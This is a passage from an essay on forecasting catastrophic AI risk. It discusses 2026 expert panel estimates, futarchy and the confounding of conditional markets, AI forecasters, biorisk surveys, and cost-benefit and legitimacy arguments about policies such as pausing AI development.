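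Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock made a more modest case for such exercises in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), written before the tournament. They accept that tournaments may improve foresight only over the next one to five years, but argue that this would still be very valuable because officials could watch for early signs of danger and adjust their policies as the forecasts change. Karger and his colleagues expect the most useful participants to be people who revise their short-range forecasts quickly, rather than visionaries who see decades ahead. This is a good argument for tournaments on risks that give several years of warning, but it gives little support to estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 and does not apply to sudden catastrophes.

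### Forecasts in 2026

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the panel's ninth survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, defined as in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

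| AI causes a catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% for rapid progress is slightly below the 12% that AI specialists gave in 2022 without assuming anything about the speed of progress. The two groups were made up of different people, so the difference does not mean that experts have become less worried. The 2022 specialists included many effective altruists, and a panel with fewer of them would probably have given lower figures then too. The choice of panelists may affect an expert median as much as several years of news about AI.

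The panel thought smaller disasters were quite likely. The experts gave a 62% chance, and the superforecasters a 70% chance, that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The public said 35%. The superforecasters were more worried than the experts, so they don't dismiss every risk from AI. Both groups thought that if such an event happens, there is a 50% chance it will happen by 2035. This implies a chance of about 31% by 2035 for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. Those figures are too close for the outcome to show which group forecasts better, but repeated questions of this kind could show whether both are too worried or not worried enough.

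Other forecasts can be checked sooner. In 2025 Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI. The experts expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031 they expected $46 billion and $70 billion. By then people will know which scenario was closer to the truth, but they will only ever be able to score the forecast for that scenario.

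AI systems have also become good forecasters. In the summer of 2025, a system from the start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a Metaculus contest, and the best systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. They can answer thousands of questions a day cheaply, so researchers could soon build track records long enough to show whether a system exaggerates small risks.

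The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock, asks AI forecasters about disasters of increasing size. It could also ask the same question in many forms. People remember their last answer and try to be consistent with it, but a researcher can restart an AI system between questions, ask for a percentage in one run and for "1 in X" in another, and measure how much the answer changes. If it changes as much as the public's answers did, neither figure would be reliable.

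However, a thousand runs of one system don't provide independent opinions. The system learned from human writing, including the published medians and the arguments behind them, so it may agree with the superforecasters only because it is repeating what they said. Several systems from different companies will have learned from much of the same material. Under reciprocal scoring, they could easily predict one another's forecasts and would score very well whether or not those forecasts were any good.

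Researchers can check only the Outlook's forecasts of smaller disasters, which may have quite different causes from the largest ones. A billion-pound accident could come from an ordinary software error that engineers fix within a week, while an event that killed 800 million people would probably require dangerous AI and a long series of failures to stop it.

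## Using conditional forecasts to choose a policy

Suppose an official believes the experts who give AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. To decide whether to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems, she also needs to know how much a pause would change the risk. Rationalists usually suggest comparing two forecasts, one assuming that the government adopts the policy and one assuming that it doesn't. Hanson calls a pair of markets that produces these forecasts a decision market.

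### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) proposes futarchy, a system of government based on decision markets. Hanson thinks democracies often adopt policies that hurt most voters even though somebody knew beforehand that they would. Under futarchy, voters would still choose the country's goals, but speculators would choose how to pursue them.

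Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. Hanson calls it GDP+ because it would start from gross domestic product and might add things like leisure, lifespan and the environment. Anyone could then pay a fee to propose a policy, and the proposal would go through four steps.

1. An exchange opens two markets in contracts that pay in proportion to GDP+ once officials have measured it.
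2. Trades in the first market count only if the government adopts the policy, and trades in the second count only if it doesn't.
3. If the price in the first market is clearly higher, the policy becomes law.
4. The exchange cancels every trade in the other market and returns the money.

Suppose GDP+ runs from 0 to 1 and each contract pays that fraction of a dollar. If the contracts that apply if a new tax is adopted trade at 62 cents, and those that apply if it is not trade at 60 cents, the tax becomes law. People who bought at 62 cents make money if GDP+ ends up above 0.62, and people who traded in the other market lose nothing.

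Hanson went through thirty-three objections and sketched rules to meet them. A proposer might pay $100,000 and get ten times as much back if the proposal passes. To catch mistakes in the welfare measure, another market could veto a policy that seemed likely to lower welfare as representatives would define it a year later. He wanted companies to try the idea first, using markets on what the share price would be if the board dismissed the chief executive. Government agencies such as central banks would try it next, before any nation did.

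The first market refunds trades if the government rejects the policy, so a trader can ignore the futures where that happens. The price she will pay reflects the average welfare she expects in the futures where the government adopts the policy, and those futures may differ from the rest in ways the policy did not cause.

### A pause that looks dangerous

Suppose advanced AI is either dangerous or fairly safe, and the public doesn't know which. Suppose also that pausing AI development would halve the risk of catastrophe in either case, and that the government has seen secret test results, so it is much more likely to pause if AI is dangerous.

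| | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is our world | 20% | 80% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | 30% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 15% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the government pauses | 80% | 10% |

Of 1,000 such worlds, 200 are dangerous. Governments pause in 160 dangerous worlds and 80 safe ones, and an average of 24.4 of these 240 worlds (10.2%) have a catastrophe. Only 40 of the other 760 worlds are dangerous, and an average of 19.2 of the 760 (2.5%) have a catastrophe. If traders can collect their winnings afterwards, a contract that pays $1 in a catastrophe will trade at about 10 cents conditional on a pause and 2.5 cents conditional on no pause. Someone who compares the two prices could conclude that a pause quadruples the risk.

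If every government paused, 34 of the 1,000 worlds (3.4%) would have a catastrophe, compared with 68 (6.8%) if none did. The official needs those two figures, but the market provides neither. The traders have made no mistake, because catastrophes follow 10.2% of pauses. That rate is high because governments pause more often in worlds that are already more dangerous, just as hospital patients die more often than other people because they were already ill.

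The same problem can also make a policy look better than it is. If the only governments that paused were careful ones that also took many other precautions, a useless pause would look effective.

### Dynomight's objection and Hanson's reply

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight raises this objection in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), using a play-money market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone over any part of Ukraine. Traders put the chance at 18%. In other markets, they put the chance of a no-fly zone at 5% and the overall chance of a launch at 6%. Launches after a no-fly zone therefore made up 0.9 percentage points of the 6% (5% of 18%). The other 5.1 points, divided by the 95% chance that NATO would not declare a no-fly zone, imply a 5.4% risk of a launch without one.

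A no-fly zone seemed to more than triple the risk. Dynomight thinks this is probably because NATO and Russian planes would clash, the obvious explanation. But a declaration would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and such leaders might send tanks as well. The prices can't show how much of the extra risk comes from the no-fly zone itself.

Measuring the outcome long after the decision solves only part of the problem. If people bet on what a company's share price will be two years after the board fires the chief executive, a later fall in the price can't have caused the firing. But suppose there are rumours that the company's new owner hates the chief executive and would wreck the company out of spite. A firing would make the rumours more credible, so the shares would be worth less afterwards even if the chief executive was terrible.

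Others had noticed the problem earlier. Hanson, who calls it decision selection bias, listed it among the difficulties in *Conditional Markets*, the slides for a 2002 talk. A LessWrong user, Anders_H, described it in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson replies that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision-maker uses information that the prices don't reflect. In his example, a board knows exactly what its company would be worth with and without the chief executive, while speculators know only the range of possibilities. Prices can then favour keeping the chief executive even when the speculators' own information favours dismissal. Hanson designed the example to be as bad as possible. He then varied the correlation between the two values and concluded that the problem is rare.

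Decision-makers' private information would probably often distort conditional forecasts about policies on extinction. Governments have classified intelligence and AI companies see their own test results first, and a measure as drastic as a pause is most likely when that private news is bad.

### Letting the price decide

Hanson's preferred solution is for the government to follow the prices. If it promised to do this whatever its secret tests showed, a pause would no longer be a sign of bad results. Traders who knew only the rest of the table would price a catastrophe at 3.4 cents with a pause and 6.8 cents without one, so the government would pause.

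In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight responds with an example involving two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. The organisers will flip the coin whose contract has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other coin. A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B. If others discover that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get her money back. If they discover that it always lands heads, the organisers will flip it and she will receive $1 per contract.

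Dynomight also proves that no change in the payouts can make traders always bid what they believe, as long as a low price cancels the bets. A trader's beliefs about what would happen in the cancelled cases can't affect her winnings, so they can't affect what she is willing to pay. But a decision-maker needs to know those beliefs too.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses Bolton Bailey's test of the coin example. Traders at first bid B misleadingly far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. Bailey revealed the truth about B a day before the market closed, and the closing prices were correct, so following them would have led to the right choice.

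Dynomight then proposed a harder version in which the market might close before anyone learned the truth about B. Each day the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30, closing the market on a 1 and revealing the truth about B on a 2. A contract on B is then worth about 74 cents, so if the market closes first, the organisers will flip the wrong coin. By the same arithmetic, traders would still prefer B if its chance of heads were only 43%.

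Hanson agrees that these prices are misleading. He thinks the problem is that information arrives after traders set a price but before somebody decides. He would announce the time in advance and pay people for their information just before the decision. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a market before each possible date and include waiting as an option. For an AI pause, that might mean a weekly choice between pausing, ruling out a pause and waiting another week.

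This answer works well for most business decisions. For decisions about extinction risk, the government would have to ignore anything it learned after the market closed, even an intelligence report of imminent disaster. That would be reckless, and few traders would expect the government to do it. If they expect it to break its promise when the news is bad enough, they will again treat a pause as a sign of danger.

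*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that prices can be misleading even if the government always follows them. Suppose someone proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that a country builds such things only in good times, they will take approval as a sign that other traders are optimistic. Contracts that count only if the government builds the bull will then be worth more, so the government will build it. The same reasoning could lead the government to reject a useful bailout, because traders would take its approval as confirmation of a coming crisis.

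A pause resembles the bailout, since its approval would suggest that other traders had found reasons to worry. This argument depends on traders still having private information when the market closes. If everything they know has already affected both prices, they learn nothing new from the approval. Hanson's short, announced decision period should help get that information into the prices when the policy is a tax or a stadium. It may not help much with AI risk, because months of discussion on that subject brought forecasters little closer together.

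### Letting officials trade

According to Hanson, decision-makers can also use a market for advice if people who have the same information as them trade in it. Suppose officials who have seen the secret tests trade until the prices reflect the results. In a dangerous world, contracts on a catastrophe will cost 15 cents with a pause and 30 cents without one. In a safe world, they will cost half a cent with a pause and 1 cent without one. The prices correctly show that the pause is safer in both worlds.

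To forecast how a policy would affect the risk of extinction, intelligence officers and AI company staff would have to bet using secret information. Rival governments and companies could then roughly infer the secrets from the prices. Hanson suggests that the armed forces could run private markets where only certain people could see prices and trade, but a small group might hold a meeting instead. Officials could also profit by choosing whichever policy made their own bets valid. Dynomight raises this worry about a company chair who bets on the share price and then decides whether to fire the chief executive.

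### Letting chance decide

Medical researchers assign treatments at random so that patients who get a drug don't differ systematically from those who don't. Dynomight describes a similar scheme for policies. The government rolls a twenty-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the government chooses the policy as it likes. On a 20, the bets count and a coin toss decides the policy. Traders in the pause example would then give the correct figures of 3.4% and 6.8%, because their bets would count only after a coin toss.

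The other bets have to be cancelled. If the government decided by coin toss in 5% of cases but let every bet stand, the prices would move only from 10.2% to 9.5% and from 2.5% to 2.7%. It would have to toss a coin in about 64% of cases before the pause looked better.

Hanson suggests a less disruptive lottery that randomly rejects about 5% of the changes the government would otherwise have accepted. One of his readers asked whether the contracts would also have to depend on the random draw, and in the pause example they would. The estimated risk would be 20.3% in a contract that counts only when the lottery cancels a pause, compared with 10.2% when the pause goes ahead. Both figures describe governments that wanted to pause, so the comparison correctly shows that pausing halves the risk.

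However, even this lottery would be very dangerous. If a pause cuts the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, a 5% chance of losing the pause adds half a point to the risk. If the catastrophe is extinction, that means about 40 million expected deaths among people now alive. Dynomight supports random decisions in principle but hopes that NATO won't use them for no-fly zones.

Random settlement could also make manipulation cheap. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a case in which bets count 1% of the time and officials otherwise choose the option with the higher price 80% of the time. A contractor could then afford to risk about 160 times the value of a government contract to keep its own price high, because it would lose the money only once in 200 times. An AI company could use the same method against a pause. Honest traders who bet against the company would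 get their money back 99 times in 100, so they would have little reason to take part. An exchange could reduce this problem by running a hundred such markets and announcing that only one will count, which would let traders use the same dollar in all of them.

*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* relies on random cancellation to defend futarchy. (EDT stands for evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news.) One reader replied that the method works only for people who agree to it. Someone who fears a lawsuit from Apple can't make Apple toss a coin before suing. Similarly, the US government could not use such a market to learn what would happen if the Chinese government paused AI development, unless the Chinese government agreed to leave the decision to chance.

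Close votes provide randomness without a lottery. Hanson has suggested election markets in which bets count only if the result is nearly tied. The same rule could apply to a legislature's vote on a pause, with bets counting only if it passes or fails by one or two votes. But most bets would never count, and a pause that barely passed might be weaker than one with broad support, since the next legislature could easily repeal it.

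### What futarchy would need for extinction

Traders also have little to gain from betting on the effects of an unlikely policy. Suppose a pause has a 3% chance of happening, and a trader finds a contract on catastrophe after a pause that costs 10 cents and is worth 20. If the pause happens, she doubles her money on average, but there is a 97% chance that she only gets a refund. Her expected profit is 3%, about what a long-term American government bond earns in one year after inflation, and she may have to wait ten years for it. Hanson admits that people profit little from backing unlikely proposals and suggests that they try them on a smaller scale first, but nobody can do that with a worldwide pause.

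A conditional market may attract few traders even when the policy is likely to be adopted. Hanson replies that a market that decides important policies can't stay small, because anyone who tries to manipulate it offers easy profits to better-informed traders. He cites laboratory experiments in which manipulation did not make prices less accurate. This is a reasonable defence of markets on taxes or interest rates, but profits give traders no incentive if a catastrophe would stop them from collecting.

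Extinction creates a worse problem for futarchy than a missing price. Traders can collect only if humanity survives, so they price welfare as if survival were certain. Suppose a pause would cut GDP+ by 2% and lower the risk of extinction from 6.8% to 3.4%. If extinction counts as zero welfare, the pause raises average welfare from 93.2% to 94.7% of its normal level. But the market prices reflect only the 2% loss, so the government rejects the pause. Futarchy would tend to reject any costly safeguard whose main benefit was to prevent extinction.

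Hanson knew of this problem in 2000. He suggested that the officials who later measure welfare could estimate how much danger the country had escaped and lower their welfare figure to account for it. Traders would then be predicting the opinion of a committee of survivors, as they do in Manifold's market on the risk this century. The survivors would probably underestimate the danger for the same reasons.

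Representatives would also have to agree on what welfare means. Hanson mentions the possibility of giving half weight to possible children and a tenth to people anywhere in the world. The weights matter a great deal for extinction, because many people worry about it mainly for the sake of future generations. A small change in the weights could reverse the choice between a richer country and a safer one, so much of the dispute over a pause would become a dispute over how to define GDP+.

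### What organisations have tried

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes conditional markets that Ford ran for its staff in the mid-2000s. Employees bet on how much interest customers would show in a new car feature if Ford tested it in market research. Features whose contracts fell below their starting price never reached the required level of interest, yet traders kept paying for those contracts. The traders may have reasoned that Ford wouldn't test an idea unless it had some merit, which would be decision selection bias. But this is weak evidence of that bias, because Ford never showed some of these features to customers and may have cancelled the bets on them.

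Some cryptocurrency organisations, such as MetaDAO, have gone further and use futarchy to decide on proposals. People trade the organisation's token at one price on the assumption that a proposal passes and at another on the assumption that it fails, and the proposal goes through if the first price is high enough. The token's price is a ready-made measure of success and is available almost at once. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* accepts that the method may suit such organisations, because a token's value depends largely on confidence, so a proposal that only signals confidence may raise that value.

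*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* concludes that even there, people must still review proposals, because a proposer can raise the "pass" price above the "fail" price without creating matching value for token holders. In *Designing Conditional Markets and Futarchy*, a talk at a conference for Ethereum developers, kas.eth and Hanson (2024) described key design questions as still open. Cryptocurrency is a sensible place to experiment because an organisation that makes a bad decision about its token can usually try again, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to decisions about extinction.

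### Conditional forecasts of biological risk

A survey can include conditional questions without refunding bets or tying up money. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates for thirteen scenarios about what large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, might be able to do. The experts' median estimates included the following.

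| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several virology teams at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are for AI companies to keep their models' parameters private and stop users from getting around safety rules, and for major economies to require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove about 90% of the added risk.

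That comparison is more useful than the one in the pause example because both forecasts assume the same dangerous ability. Some confounding remains, since governments might require screening only after a narrow escape, and those that require it might also take other precautions. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is harder to interpret because, if AI matches the virologists by early 2026 as the scenario assumes, it has probably gained other dangerous abilities too.

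Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Anyone who takes the survey at face value should therefore start from 1.5%, not 0.3%. These numbers will be very difficult to check. One forecast implies a 98.5% chance that 2028 passes without such an epidemic and another implies 99.6%, so that outcome would be almost no evidence for either. People will also learn only what happens under the policies that governments adopt.

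### Can AI forecasters estimate effects?

In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten article, Scott Alexander reports that several companies already offer AI forecasts on conditional questions. He talked to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which had tested AI on such questions about a year earlier. The AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand them. The researchers think AI is still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but they expect it to improve gradually and plan to have a better measure within months.

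The researchers also suggested combining many conditional forecasts into a causal one. In the pause example, an AI forecaster would estimate the risk separately for dangerous and safe worlds, with and without a pause. It would then weight the estimates by the chance of each kind of world, using 20% for dangerous and 80% for safe whether or not the government pauses. This gives the correct risks of 3.4% with a pause and 6.8% without one. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but easy for a machine.

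The method works only if the list includes every important factor that affects both the policy and the outcome, and leaves out anything the policy itself changes. For example, treating "companies slow down" as a fixed background fact would hide part of what a pause does. Dynomight considered a version of this for markets and disliked it because choosing the right factors is hard and sometimes impossible. AI forecasters can consider factors nobody will ever observe, such as whether AI was dangerous all along, which a market can't do because it couldn't settle the bets. But nobody could check those parts of the forecast. Alexander says at least one company is trying something similar, and no study has tested how well it works.

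The institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on many times from the same point. If a player signs a treaty in half of the runs and refuses in the other half, the difference in results shows the treaty's effect. Researchers can then compare an AI's causal forecasts with the true effects and see whether it does worse on causal questions than on ordinary and conditional ones. A system that confuses causal and conditional questions in Freeciv would probably do so in politics as well. A good result would be less informative, because Freeciv has fixed rules and the system's training data may include a great deal about how people play it.

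Alexander wants to use AI forecasters to find out which strategies would reduce existential risk, but both AI forecasters and top human forecasters have done badly on questions about AI. In the summer of 2026, he writes, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, that year. He counts this as one of their failures to foresee fast progress. He asked the institute's researchers whether they could correct for this by telling an AI forecaster to assume very fast progress. The researchers said this doesn't work, because the system raises all its estimates about AI without working out what else would follow.

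## From a probability of catastrophe to a policy

Suppose every expert agreed that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A government would still have to decide how much to spend on reducing that risk, what to forbid and who should bear the cost. Rationalists usually start from expected value, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War. A 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000.

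Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they will pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, a policy that cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth is worth $80 trillion if the risk is 1%, and $0.8 trillion if it is 0.01%. So even a sceptic's estimate of the risk can seem to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

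The larger total shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes to $10,000 for every person alive, more than most of them earn in a year. The $10 million figure also comes from a rich country, and economists estimated it from people's choices about much smaller risks, such as whether to take a slightly more dangerous job for higher pay.

### What the forecast leaves out

Let p be the chance of extinction, r the fraction of that risk a policy removes, and C its cost. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, so the policy is worth its cost if

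p × r × $80,000 trillion > C.

A forecast of extinction supplies only p. The table shows how high p must be before a policy is worth adopting.

| Cost of the policy | It removes a tenth of the risk | It removes a hundredth | It removes a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.000125% | 0.00125% | 0.0125% |
| $400 billion | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| $10 trillion | 0.125% | 1.25% | 12.5% |

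Suppose a long pause in AI development costs $10 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI would justify the pause, but the 0.088% from the top-scoring fifth of them would not. If the pause removes only a hundredth of the risk, neither figure would justify it. The effect of a policy therefore matters as much as the probability of extinction, but far fewer people have tried to estimate that effect. Conditional forecasts don't settle how large it is, because they may reflect the circumstances in which governments adopt a policy rather than what the policy does.

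Even wide disagreement about p may not matter when a policy is cheap. The political writer Richard Hanania discusses a December 2024 survey in which AI researchers gave a median chance of 10% for extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter said 1% or less, and another quarter said 25% or more. He asks what a non-expert should do with such numbers. One of his readers replied that the right policies would be very similar at 2% and 17%. The table mostly supports this, because only one policy in it, the most expensive and least effective, is worth adopting at 17% but not at 2%.

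A policy can also increase the risk. If one country stops developing AI, less careful developers elsewhere may take the lead. If a mistaken policy raises the risk from 1% to 1.05%, it adds four million expected deaths. The same proportional increase in a 0.01% risk adds 40,000. A high probability makes it more urgent to find the right policy, but officials can't identify that policy from the probability alone.

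It is often unclear what policies a forecast assumes. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The chance of disaster is close to zero because of the deflection mission, so the low chance is no reason to cancel it. Similarly, some people may give AI a low chance of causing extinction because they expect governments to regulate it. An official who cites their forecasts as a reason not to regulate has misunderstood them. Asking for the risk if nobody does anything would help with asteroids, but it makes less sense for AI, because companies have to make their systems controllable to sell them.

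The forecast also doesn't determine who should pay to reduce the risk. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, explains why nobody volunteers. If one country pays, every other country benefits for free. Future generations may have the most to gain, but they can't vote or contribute. Companies profit from making AI more capable, but much of the benefit of their safety research goes to competitors and the public. Leigh's argument is a good reason to expect too little spending on safety, though it doesn't determine how to divide the cost between countries, or between AI companies and taxpayers.

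### Spending on people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on prevention. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to calculate a 17% chance of at least one such event in a century, or about 1.85% in the next decade.

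They then propose a package of measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, better laboratory safety, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and estimate its benefit as follows.

1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
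2. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package passes the test even though most of these assumptions are cautious. With less cautious ones (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

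The first step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about r that no tournament has tested. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 percentage points, only about 3% of the risk they start from. The superforecasters' medians imply a risk per decade of about 0.13% for extinction and 1.2% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The risk of losing five billion people should lie between the two, so on these forecasts the package would have to remove between a twentieth and a half of that risk to break even.

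Their case for the pandemic measures is much stronger. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and they estimate that pandemics of that size happen about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. A government can accept this argument without believing any forecast of human extinction.

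Leigh describes similar results for AI by the economist Charles Jones. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified even if people care nothing about future generations. In his main version, which also assumes no concern for future generations, the figure is above 8%. Jones compares this with the roughly 4% of GDP it made sense to spend on limiting deaths from COVID-19. The comparison makes such spending sound less outlandish, but the right amount still depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the money would reduce the risk.

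### Pascal's mugging

Maximizing expected value leads to much stranger choices when the stakes have no limit, which is how Pascal's mugger makes handing over five dollars look like a good deal. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) think existential risk raises the same problem because of how some philosophers count future people.

Bostrom considered a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people could one day exist. On those figures, lowering the risk of extinction by one billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would save 10³² lives on average. Almost any project with a conceivable link to human survival would then take priority over every hospital in the world. Philosophers call a rule that ranks projects this way fanatical.

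People who worry about AI usually reply that their probabilities aren't tiny. Cremer and Kemp say this avoids the problem, since it leaves open what to do about risks that really are improbable. They are right about that, but the reply is enough for someone who sincerely believes the risk from AI is 10%.

Counting only people now alive deals with the problem more directly, because it caps the possible loss at eight billion lives. A one-in-a-trillion risk then amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, so at $10 million per life, eliminating it is worth about $80,000 and an official can ignore it. A 1 in 10,000 risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which is too many to ignore. Engineers take seriously a 1 in 10,000 chance that a vital part of a nuclear power station will fail, and nobody regards that as a case of Pascal's mugging.

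Shulman and Thornley recommend this limit for political reasons. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would remove such a government from office. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by almost as much, and could go further whenever citizens are willing to pay for it. Other people concerned about extinction doubt that voters like cost-benefit analysis any better, though civil servants do use it.

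Narayanan and Kapoor find the limit unsatisfactory because even a 1% chance of billions of deaths could justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. The table supports this if a pause would remove a tenth of the risk. But this is no longer Pascal's problem, because a 1% chance of losing eight billion lives is a good reason to act. The argument then depends on whether anyone has good enough evidence for the 1%.

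### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that acts on a probability of catastrophe owes people an explanation, because it uses force on people who may disagree. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on open releases of AI models, which would stop companies from publishing models for anyone to download and modify. People who benefit from open models would lose out, and they are entitled to ask why. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academics or companies using the same forecasts for their own purposes.

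Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials understand the numbers. They suspect that experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which officials then interpret only as vague fears. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

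An employee of Metaculus replied that words are worse than numbers. When 23 NATO officers were asked what various expressions of likelihood meant, their answers differed widely. A person who states a number can be held to it, and officials who refuse to use numbers still act on some idea of what is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates. The Metaculus employee asks how much the risk would increase and what range they mean.

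This is a good defence of stating numbers, but it only partly answers the objection about legitimacy. A government will have to act before anyone can check a forecaster's estimate of extinction by 2100, so citizens can examine only her reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can help with this, and praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' arguments in detail. They think officials should ignore surveys that merely ask many researchers for a number.

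Their principle also applies to the people who build AI. Reasonable people can reject the developers' belief that superintelligence is safe enough to develop, and if the developers are wrong, those people will die too. Véliz told The Irish Times that the people who bear most of the risk are not making the decisions, and compared AI executives to bankers before the 2008 financial crisis. A company that takes a 1% chance of killing people imposes a burden on them without their agreement, as a ban on open models does.

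### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on anyone who wants restrictions. They list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk from AI, and leave out reasons why they might underestimate it. They explain in a note that advocates use high estimates to justify limits on freedom, so those are the ones that need defending. They would examine low estimates just as closely if someone used them to justify such limits.

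Several readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would do more harm than good. One reader, who put the risk at about 1 in 10,000, imagined reliable but vague news that aliens will reach Earth in twenty years. Governments would have no reference class and no theory of how aliens behave, but they would still be foolish to ignore the news. AI lies somewhere between that case and Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a forecaster who announces an alien landing without evidence. Companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, which is some reason to expect it, but the evidence that it would kill everyone is much weaker.

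Other readers replied that restrictions could be extremely harmful too. They were right, so a general rule about the burden of proof can't settle the matter. Courts make prosecutors prove guilt because they think jailing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Drug regulators make companies prove that a medicine is safe because they think selling a poisonous drug is worse than keeping a safe one off the market. To decide who should bear the burden of proof for AI, a government still has to compare the harm from an unnecessary restriction with the harm from a missing one, and consider how likely each is.

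### Whose values and whose numbers

Cremer and Kemp object to the people and values behind the estimates. They say a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. It combines three beliefs: that people should use technology to become something better than human; that the best future contains the most total happiness, however many people share it; and that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now. They doubt that much of humanity holds all three. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief. Another survey, of 760 members of a transhumanist association, found that 90% were men.

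These values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity could live in peace and equality for a billion years and still suffer an existential catastrophe if it stopped developing technology. Someone who doesn't share his values may consider that future a success. Assigning that future the same loss as extinction in an expected-value calculation would hide this disagreement.

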